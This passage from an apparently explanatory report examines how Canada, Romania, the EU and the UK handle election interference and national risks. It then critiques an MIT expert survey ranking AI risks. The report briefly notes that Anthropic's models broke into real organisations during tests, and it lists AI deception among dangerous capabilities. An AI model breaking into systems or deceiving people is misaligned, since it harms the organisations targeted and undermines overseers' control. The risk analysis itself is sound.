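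Commissioner Marie-Josée Hogue examined both elections for the Foreign Interference Commission's *Public Inquiry Into Foreign Interference in Federal Electoral Processes and Democratic Institutions*. She found the 2021 decision reasonable at the time but did not believe the media would reliably correct themselves, because by the time a false story fades "it may often be too late". She concluded that interference had not changed which party governed, but that there was a reasonable possibility the stories had affected the result in Chiu's constituency.

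Hogue thought the loss of public confidence was perhaps the greatest harm. Much of that loss came from media reports in 2023 that drew on leaked intelligence and gave an incomplete picture. The panel had avoided disrupting the campaigns, but Canadians learned about the interference years later and in fragments.

The Foreign Interference Commission's *Recommendations to Better Protect Against Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Institutions* (2025) called the threshold "very high". Hogue suggested letting the panel take less drastic steps, for example when interference affected only a few constituencies. She also wanted the government to publicise how the panel made decisions and to consider adding a trusted member from outside the civil service.

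Canadian officials tried the gentler approach in the election of April 2025. They held five weekly press briefings, which the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025) describes as the first of their kind. On 7 April they announced that an account on the Chinese platform WeChat was running an information operation about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and attributed the operation to China. They spoke only in general terms about a network of websites amplifying Russian state media, because few people were engaging with it and naming it might have brought it an audience.

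The case of Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate, was harder. Chinese authorities had offered a reward for his arrest, and officials knew early in the campaign that he was the target of online attacks. On 31 March they spoke publicly about this kind of repression but left out the details, partly to protect Tay's privacy and partly to avoid spreading the attacks. They described the operation against him on 21 April, the last day of advance voting. The panel had concluded that the election remained free and fair, including in Tay's constituency, but anyone there who had already voted had done so without this information.

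The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)* has since replaced the protocol. It lists responses short of a formal announcement, such as informing candidates, contacting platforms and using diplomatic channels. It also adds a sixth member to the panel, from outside government, though the panel can operate without one. The panel had proposed such a member to the parties in March 2025, but not all of them agreed. The threshold for a formal announcement remains high so that the panel does not obstruct democratic debate.

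### The European Democracy Shield

The European Commission announced its own plan, the European Democracy Shield, in November 2025. It proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which member states can join voluntarily, to share expertise and warnings about information manipulation. The Commission also promised a network of fact-checkers and an incidents and crisis protocol under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that already requires large platforms to assess systemic risks. The protocol is meant to help national and European authorities respond together to large or cross-border information operations.

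This could have helped Romania before the first round, since TikTok operates across the EU and a national regulator sees only part of what happens on it. But it would not have resolved the question before the court, because running elections is still a national responsibility and the shield gives the Commission no power to annul one or to decide when a court should.

### Whether to act or wait

The table below simplifies the court's choice to four outcomes. A threat is "real" if interference changed who reached the run-off, and "false" if there was no interference or it made no difference. The numbers are invented units of harm.

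| | Real threat | False threat |
|---|---|---|
| Act (annul) | Voters get a fairer contest but lose months and the votes they cast: 30 | A court discards a valid result, and many voters stop trusting elections: 80 |
| Wait | A candidate who advanced unfairly may govern for five years: 100 | The election goes ahead: 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the threat is real, annulling has an expected harm of 30*p* + 80(1 − *p*), and waiting has an expected harm of 100*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 53%, so on these numbers the court should annul only if it thinks the threat is more likely real than not. If a mistaken annulment did half as much harm, the threshold would drop to about 36%. Two judges who agree on the evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much harm a mistaken annulment would do.

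Now suppose that officials can issue a warning before the vote, which does 10 units of harm if the threat is false and reduces the harm from a real one from 100 to 60. Warning is better than silence when *p* is above 20%, and annulling is better than warning only when *p* is above 70%. Having a less harmful option makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, but it also means that annulment requires stronger evidence. This supports Hogue's recommendation of intermediate measures. In Romania the public learned of the intelligence ten days after the first round, too late for a warning to protect that vote.

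Waiting is worthwhile only if better evidence is likely to arrive in time. Canada's panel used the days before its April briefing to seek more information about Tay's campaign. The Romanian court had two days before the run-off, and two years of investigation have not established how many votes the TikTok campaign changed. A court that requires proof of such an effect may never be able to act. Philip Rycroft, who reviewed foreign financial interference in British politics, also found its impact so far "difficult to ascertain", according to the House of Lords Library (2026).

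Wrongly annulling an election and wrongly letting it proceed both have effects that cannot be fully reversed. Romanians got another election, but Georgescu's supporters could not vote for him in it, and a later finding that the annulment was wrong would not give them back that choice. If the court had let the run-off go ahead and Georgescu had won unfairly, a later finding that he had done so would not have undone the laws and appointments made during his presidency.

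Legislators could make the choice less arbitrary by tying the first response to something investigators can check within days. For example, if payments to promote a candidate exceed a set sum and do not appear in the candidate's accounts, the law could require their immediate publication and a public hearing before the court confirms any result. Nobody would first have to prove that a foreign state was behind the money. The court would still have to judge whether the breach was serious enough to annul the vote, but only after hearing the candidate's answer.

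## The United Kingdom's registers of sudden and slow risks

Romania's judges had to decide what counts as an attack on an election while an attack was apparently under way. British officials try to answer such questions in advance. In July 2026 they added interference in democratic processes to the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could affect the whole country. A companion document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, covers problems that develop more slowly, including AI and disinformation.

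### How a risk gets its place on the matrix

The newest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. A government department is responsible for each risk, and its officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario with help from outside experts. Panels of technical and scientific specialists, each led by an independent chair, then review the work, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

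Officials estimate the chance that each scenario will happen and put it in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or over 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, the estimate covers the next five years. For malicious acts such as cyber attacks, it covers only the next two, because these threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK Government's guide to the register.

Both kinds of risk go on the same matrix, which shows the chance of an attack over two years but of an accident over five. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 5–25% chance over two years works out at 12–51% over five. An attack is therefore more than twice as likely in any given year as an accident at the same point in the same band.

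The impact score covers seven kinds of consequence: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a risk that would be disastrous in one respect can score highly even if it would be harmless in the other six.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) put figures on the levels. A moderate risk involves 41–200 deaths or a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, a significant one 201–1,000 deaths or billions of pounds, and a catastrophic one more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions. These boundaries imply an exchange rate between lives and money. The boundary between moderate and significant equates about 200 deaths with £1 billion, or £5 million per death. The next equates 1,000 deaths with £10 billion, or £10 million per death.

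### What the 2026 edition added

The register now has 95 entries, up from 89 the year before, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) counts seven new risks and one removed risk, the loss of Russian gas supplies, but it describes eight risks as new. Two of the eight, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network, are not mainly digital. The other six are below.

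| New entry | Period | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | Five years | 5–25% | Significant |
| National disruption to data infrastructure | Five years | 5–25% | Significant |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Two years | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Two years | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Two years | 5–25% | Moderate |
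| Interference in democratic processes | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The first two scores come from the matrix in the UK Government's guide, and the scores for the three attacks come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The magazine calls a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely", while the guide labels the same band "High". Both descriptions are reasonable, because a 5–25% chance is high for a national emergency but still well below 50%.

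In the data scenario, a sophisticated attacker breaks into one or more data centres where companies rent space for their servers. Recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. In the police scenario, officers lose access to intelligence, and some prosecutions are weakened or collapse. The worst effects last several days and the disruption lasts months.

In the water scenario, destructive malware leaves a water company unable to monitor or control its systems, and recovery takes several months. The attack is rated moderate. The separate entry for water infrastructure failure was raised to catastrophic in 2026, after new analysis showed that it would damage essential services far more than officials had expected. The ratings probably differ by two levels because the cyber scenario involves only one company. A planner who read only the cyber entry could easily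 underestimate the harm from losing water.

### Digital resilience failure, step by step

Officials wrote the entry for digital resilience failure using lessons from the CrowdStrike outage, but the scenario is considerably worse. In it, communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting shut down, and many smartphones stop working.

Because the failure is an accident, its 5–25% likelihood covers five years, equivalent to about 1–6% a year. On the 2023 scale, a significant impact means hundreds of deaths or costs of billions of pounds, though the rating may instead reflect one of the other dimensions of impact. Digital failure has the same likelihood and impact ratings as severe space weather, heavy snow and an outbreak of a disease like Ebola.

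That position is only a best estimate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government's range is 1% to over 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact, which covers nine of the matrix's 25 squares. Counting only financial losses, the expected cost could be anywhere from about £1 million (1% of £100 million) to more than £2.5 billion (25% of £10 billion). A range this wide gives very little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention, so the entry is useful mainly as a description of what might go wrong.

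### An entry for democracy

The entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election infrastructure, "deterioration of the online information space", intimidation of candidates or voters, hacking and leaking of sensitive political information, and foreign involvement in any of these. The guide mentions this new risk in a single line without a score. Infosecurity Magazine gives scores for the cyber entries but not for this one.

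Any score would be hard to interpret, because the definition combines sudden events with slow decline. Officials could estimate the chance that hackers will leak a party's emails within two years, but the deterioration of the online information space meets the government's definition of a chronic risk. None of the seven impact dimensions is named after democratic institutions, so officials would have to score damage to them under another heading, such as security or public behaviour. The score for an annulled election like Romania's, which causes no deaths, would depend almost entirely on which heading they chose.

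Still, putting the risk on the register has a practical effect even without a number, because it makes a department responsible for planning.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published its first Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. It lists 26 slow risks in seven groups, ranging from antimicrobial resistance to skills shortages. The technology group includes the impacts of AI, growing reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies. Disinformation is in the group for societal risks. End-to-end encryption is also listed but has no chapter, because officials were still reviewing the analysis of that risk.

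Each chapter describes the current evidence, how the risk could develop and examples of measures against it. Officials first gathered research and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to imagine possible futures, and finally mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. They chose this method over scoring likelihood and impact because probability estimates are poorly suited to chronic risks, which are "systemic and enduring".

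Organisations can use the analysis to run their own workshops. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. One official example begins with AI-designed ransomware, which makes cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. Companies try to hire more security staff, but there aren't enough qualified people, so many firms remain exposed. The group traces the consequences from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond, then decides what to change now and what to stop doing.

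This is a sensible way to think about how AI might change elections, where any percentage would be mostly guesswork. It is much less helpful for setting priorities, because a minister couldn't tell from the chapters whether disinformation deserves more money than plant pests. The assessments are also nearly impossible to prove wrong, since a future that never happens could still have been possible. The government planned to publish the next analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029, a long time to leave a chapter on AI unrevised.

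### Connecting the two lists

Whenever officials update an acute risk, the responsible department must now provide evidence of how chronic risks contribute to it or make it worse. For digital failure, this could mean showing how dependence on a few technology companies would allow one fault to spread further.

The rule makes it harder for departments to ignore slow change, but it still excludes any loss of public trust that never contributes to an emergency.

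Some problems could reasonably go on either list, and the choice affects who has to prepare. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister Dan Jarvis replied, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. None of the additions announced in July was a loss-of-control scenario. The guide treats AI mainly as something that worsens other risks, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

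The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2025 that the government should urgently add acute AI risks to the register. Its case became stronger within weeks of the new edition, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. The break-ins did little damage, but they were distinct events that happened on specific dates. AI can cause both slow and sudden harm, so it can be on both lists.

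The existing cyber entries may also need revision soon. *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 warning from the National Cyber Security Centre, predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The register also assesses malicious risks over two years, so the scores published in July should already reflect most of this danger. If they don't, the 5–25% estimate for an attack on a water company may be too low.

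Four MPs from different parties raised a similar problem with foreign technology in a letter that one of them published in *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026). They were concerned that another country could use its laws to force a technology company to interfere with services in Britain or cut them off. The dominance of global technology companies is already on the chronic list, but a shutdown ordered by a foreign government would happen suddenly and require a plan.

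### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

The bands discard information that can change how two risks rank. Suppose one accident has a 4% chance of costing £9 billion and another has a 6% chance of costing £1.5 billion. Both fall in the "significant" impact band, but the second falls in a higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks it higher. Yet its expected loss is £90 million, a quarter of the first accident's £360 million.

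The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that the errors can be much worse than this. He imagined a matrix of four squares, with probability and severity each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A risk is rated high if it is above 0.5 on both measures, medium if above on one, and low if above on neither.

Now suppose that a risk's probability and severity always add up to 0.75, so more severe risks are less likely. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14. One with a probability of 0.60 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.09. Every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless" because, in cases like this, someone who used one to decide what to fix first would do worse than someone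 choosing at random.

National emergencies fit this pattern to some extent, because the most destructive ones tend to be rare. But the British matrix is better designed than the one in Cox's example. The upper limits of its likelihood and death toll bands both increase fivefold at each step. A risk one band less likely but one band deadlier therefore has roughly the same expected number of deaths, and officials can take that into account when they compare squares. The remaining error comes from grouping different risks in the same square, such as a 5% chance of 201 deaths (about 10 expected deaths) and a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths (250 expected deaths).

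The top level has no upper limit, which makes the error there much larger. A new pandemic and a water failure are both rated catastrophic, with a 5–25% chance. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over 200 times the minimum for that level, and there is no obvious reason to expect a water failure to come close. Similarly, a digital outage that cost Britain £10 billion and one that cost £500 billion would both score five out of five.

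The matrix is still useful for its main job, which is to help officials check that they have plans for a wide range of emergencies. For that, it hardly matters whether digital failure is the fifth or the fifteenth most serious risk, and the estimates are too uncertain to rank precisely anyway. But the matrix becomes dangerous if ministers use it to divide up a budget. A better basis for spending would be how much harm each measure prevents per pound, and a risk's square on the matrix contains almost no information about that.

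### The wrong pandemic

The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planning had centred on a single worst case, influenza, and on coping with a virus after it had spread. Officials gave too little thought to stopping a different kind of virus from spreading, for example through mass testing and contact tracing. The 2017 register listed emerging infectious diseases separately, but with an estimate of no more than 100 deaths.

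The inquiry recommended that the government assess several scenarios for each kind of risk and how different emergencies might combine. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, based on a review of the classified assessment, had already recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty.

The government has accepted part of the criticism. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that its pandemic scenario was based on influenza and says its approach now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The 2026 register includes a scenario in which "disease X", an unknown pathogen, makes up to half the population ill. Officials are also reviewing the whole assessment method, including whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and intend to make changes from 2027, three years after the inquiry reported. Until then, the register will mostly continue to give one worst case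 per risk.

The new digital entry could repeat the old mistake, because it is based on an outage in which computers crash and everyone notices. A fault that slowly corrupted banks' records while their computers kept running would require different preparations, such as old backups that the fault could not reach and an official with the authority to halt payments. A country could be well prepared for another CrowdStrike outage without having either of these.

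### What preparation followed

British planners identify consequences that many emergencies share, such as disrupted services or large numbers of deaths, and build general capabilities to deal with them instead of writing a separate plan for every scenario. There are 23 of these capabilities, and in 2026 the government set up its first team to challenge its own assessment of them. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities fell short.

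The largest test so far was Exercise PEGASUS, a pandemic exercise that ran over three main days. Its early findings informed a pandemic strategy published in March 2026. The Cabinet Office reports that it has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, and that in December 2025 it piloted independent panels to examine the government's plans for the most serious emergencies.

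Several measures address digital failures more directly. The government published a plan to protect its own systems from cyber attacks. In June 2026 it also published a four-year cyber strategy for the energy sector. Officials planned to pilot an index of how well critical infrastructure could withstand such attacks. If it works, the index would help more than another strategy, because it could show whether the country was becoming safer.

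When the register appeared, the government had yet to launch a public campaign that ministers had promised for later in 2026. The campaign would encourage households to prepare for severe weather, cyber attacks and the loss of power, water or phone signal. The UK government's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned more than 10,000 adults between February and May, giving officials a baseline for judging the campaign's effect.

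The second is Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, planned for 2027, which the Cabinet Office describes as the largest home defence exercise in decades. Ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to spend several days responding to simulated hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Officials are also updating the "War Books", the classified crisis plans that the government last revised in 2004.

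Most of these are activities and documents, and they do not measure how much less harm a digital failure would do now. In March 2026 Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy suggested that the UK Resilience Academy apply a more demanding test by checking plans against the estimated impacts of the register's worst-case scenarios. For a digital failure, the academy could ask how many hospitals and emergency call centres would still function on the third day without communications, and compare that number with the deaths the scenario assumes.

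The measures to protect democracy are mostly preventive. In the week before the register came out, the government announced tougher checks on political donations from companies and a cap on donations from overseas. These could reduce the chance of interference, but they would not help officials decide what to tell voters if it happened. Local councils run British elections, yet the government's recent assessments of local emergency capabilities, which range from animal disease to telecoms, have no category for a disrupted vote. The 2027 exercise could fill part of that gap if it includes an attack on an election, but its scenario will remain classified.

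## The MIT expert survey that put deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

British officials score sudden risks but not slow ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland tried to score both together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm 24 AI risks would cause between 2025 and 2030. They used a single scale that covers deaths, money, democracy and seven other kinds of harm.

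The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Interpreting that finding requires knowing how the researchers defined a catastrophe and how far to trust the experts.

### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the group's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and each expert can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation. The written reasons help people notice when they disagree only because they read a question differently.

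RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the early 1950s. In an early experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers were between 167 and 360. This closer agreement was not evidence that the experts were right, and their estimates were never tested.

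The MIT study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, someone gives 20 points to negligible, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. That person puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and the average severity is 2.55 out of 5. This method lets an expert say that a risk will probably do moderate harm but might do far worse.

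The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no further safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

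### What the experts expected

The five risks with the highest average severity are below. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts. They don't cover the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
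| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities of AI systems, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, that could cause harm through misuse, an accident or the system's own behaviour. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states, which may lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" is what AI systems spread by mistake.

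The order of these five means very little, since their average severity ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, bringing the total to five risks. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Power centralisation means that wealth and power become concentrated among those who own or control powerful AI. The experts thought mitigations would cut the chance of it causing a catastrophe by about two-fifths, compared with nearly three-fifths for competitive dynamics. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

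Two other risks directly affect democracy. "Disinformation and influence" is the deliberate use of AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship. "Loss of consensus reality" means personalised misinformation leaving people without a shared set of facts. All the experts could pick up to three risks that worried them most, and 22.1% picked the first of these and 21.6% the second. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%) were picked by more experts.

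The experts also thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable groups, and that information, finance and national security were the most exposed industries. They placed the main responsibility for acting on developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same split exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the risk but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent the harm. In those industries, enforceable standards and legal liability push the responsible parties to act, and AI has few equivalents so far. The survey did not cover which measures would work, so it is more useful for deciding who should prepare than what they should do.

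### One level for a million deaths and the end of democracy

The researchers adapted their severity scale from two earlier ones. Three of its ten kinds of harm are enough to show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
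| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The scale gives some odd results. If the covert campaign in Romania in 2024 were classed only as election interference, it would be "minor", on the same level as losing $10,000. The CrowdStrike outage, which cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, would be "severe", the same rating as an authoritarian takeover of a country.

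The scale also has a gap. The researchers first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test with six experts, partly because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. They did not raise the top of the "severe" level, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One expert asked which level to choose for such a loss.

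Like the impact levels in the British register, the top level implies an exchange rate between money and lives. It equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per life. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million in 2024, 137 times as much, for deciding whether safety measures are worth their cost. At that value, a loss of $100 billion equals about 7,300 deaths, which the scale would class as only severe. The financial threshold would have to be $13.7 trillion to match a million deaths.

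The American figure is probably too high for a worldwide comparison. It is based on what Americans will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death, and most of the world's people have much less to spend. But even a tenth of that figure would be nearly 14 times the rate implied by the survey. The rate is also inconsistent within the scale. The "severe" level starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per life, ten times the rate at the top level.

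Saeri and colleagues say that the levels are broad bands and don't claim that their boundaries are equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the top level runs from losses equivalent to 7,300 deaths, at the American value, to an outcome equivalent to 100 million. The worst outcome would be nearly 14,000 times as bad as the mildest, yet both would count as a catastrophe in the survey.

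Because the financial threshold is low, harms can reach the top of the scale most easily through financial losses. One expert noted that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. Under the survey's threshold, a life is therefore worth one year of a software engineer's pay. Another expert wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and considered a catastrophe to be under way. Scams on that scale ruin many people, but $20 billion is less than 0.02% of annual world output.

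It was also unclear which losses to blame on AI. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write an email for a fraud that would have succeeded anyway. The whole loss would count under the first reading, but almost none of it under the second. If experts used the first reading, their estimates would rise as AI spread through the economy, even if the world became no more dangerous.

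### The rule of scoring by the worst harm

MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the highest level any of them reached. This prevents a terrible harm to democracy from being averaged away with nine mild harms, but it also gives every risk ten ways to count as catastrophic. If an expert thinks each kind of harm has an independent 2% chance of reaching the top level, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, the same as the panel's figure for power centralisation.

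Some experts may have been thinking of lost jobs or financial losses rather than the fall of democracy, so that 18% can't be read as the chance that AI will bring democracy down. One expert who rated power centralisation justified part of the estimate by the money that investors and creditors would lose if large AI companies squeezed out smaller rivals. The published figure can't be split by kind of harm because the experts gave only one set of points per risk.

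The rule also weakens one of the researchers' claims about policy. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, announced that catastrophic risks from AI are "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Saeri and colleagues' examples of such thresholds are guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. A 10% chance that a dam would kill a million people within five years would be intolerable, but the same chance that AI will be involved in $100 billion of losses worldwide might not be, especially if AI also produced large benefits.

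### Why the 18 risks can't simply be combined

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of happening by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. If they were independent, it would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they overlapped completely, so that any catastrophe counted under all 18 headings, it would be only 10%. If they formed five independent groups, with complete overlap inside each, it would be about 41%. Some of the survey's estimates are well above 10%. The highest is 21.5%, and the overall chance can't be lower than that.

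The risks overlap. If terrorists used AI to design a biological weapon, their attack would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Other risks on the list are harmful mainly because they cause the rest. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, reasoning that it leads directly to other harms, such as unsafe releases. Adding that 40% to the estimates for those harms would count the same disasters twice.

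An average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A 10% average could mean that every expert said 10%, or that one in ten was certain of a catastrophe and the rest saw no chance of one. If the same tenth of the panel were certain of all 18 catastrophes and the rest ruled them all out, either all 18 would happen or none would, depending on which group was right. The real answers were less extreme, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

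The researchers warn against interpreting their results as showing a high chance of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask experts for that probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. One more question about the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have been more informative than any calculation from the 24 separate answers.

### Who the experts were

To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. About 79% of those who reported their region were from Europe or North America, and only nine people worked for a leading AI company.

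People who study AI risk and volunteer for a long survey about it are probably more worried than other AI experts. The design may have added to this, because each person rated only the risks in their own specialism. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between risks, but not of the percentages, because experts who can tell the risks apart may still overestimate how likely they are.

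The ranking also depended on whether specialists did the scoring. The whole panel ranked overreliance on AI eighth among its worries, but the specialists who scored severity placed it only twentieth. The finding that environmental harm stays above 10% with mitigations comes from at most 34 people, the smallest group for any of the 24 risks.

The experts gave their last answers to the survey in November 2025, eight months before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. The experts might give higher figures for dangerous capabilities today.

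### How well experts forecast

Expert elicitation has a mixed record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts. He later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people who were unusually accurate in forecasting competitions, often on subjects they had no special training in.

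In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They estimated the chance of various disasters, then worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Afterwards, the typical AI expert still put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the typical superforecaster put it at about 2%. For 2030, the estimates were 0.35% and 0.01%.

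Those figures are much lower than the MIT results, but the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths rather than one million, and it did not count financial losses, so someone could consistently believe both. Saeri and colleagues make this point, and add that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. But if a risk the panel put at 10% were really 1%, a government would probably prepare for it quite differently.

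In a narrower comparison, Frick, writing for RAND's forecasting programme, also reported that forecasters on its INFER platform were more sceptical of rapid change from AI disinformation than the comparison group, although both groups gave similar reasons. Frick suggested that forecasters may have learned that major changes are uncommon.

That habit is usually helpful, but it can fail when a technology moves quickly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. One did, so both groups had greatly underestimated AI's progress. A later review of the questions that could be settled by 2025 found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and that there was no clear link between a person's accuracy on those questions and how much danger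 they expected by 2100. We therefore can't yet use short-term results to decide which group to believe about catastrophes.

More discussion may not settle it either. In a 2023 experiment, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate for several weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' barely moved from 0.1%. By the end, both sides mostly understood each other's arguments. They disagreed about how the world works over decades, and nothing either side could identify in the near future would have brought their estimates much closer together.

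Some assessors avoid the difficulty by giving no probabilities, as RAND did when it assessed AI for the US government. An advantage of the MIT approach is that its estimates can be checked against later events. If none of the 18 catastrophes has happened by 2030, that will be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, though weak evidence if the risks overlap heavily. But it would be much harder to agree on whether ten years of scams amounted to a catastrophe than on how many people had died.

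### Whose values the scale contains

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised how academics study human extinction and global catastrophe. They argued that the field had developed around the moral views of a small, unrepresentative group, and that its definitions assumed those views. If a catastrophe is defined as whatever destroys humanity's potential, for example, someone has to decide which futures are worth having. They wanted researchers to separate the study of risk from any one moral theory, and to give the public more say over risks that affect everyone.

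These critics wrote years before the MIT study, which doesn't rely on the theory they attacked most, but their argument still applies to its severity scale. The research team adapted the levels and six experts tested them, but nobody asked the public whether authoritarian lock-in should share a level with a $100 billion loss. The choice of columns is also a moral judgement. The scale has no column for harm to animals or to AI systems, so the experts struggled to rate the risk to AI welfare, and the researchers left it out of their main charts.

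The researchers say that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%, so the count of 18 out of 24 depends partly on the definitions they chose. They argue that a survey of such varied harms needs a common scale, and say they used the best one they could find. They also acknowledge that its levels may be easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social change, which is hard to quantify in any case.

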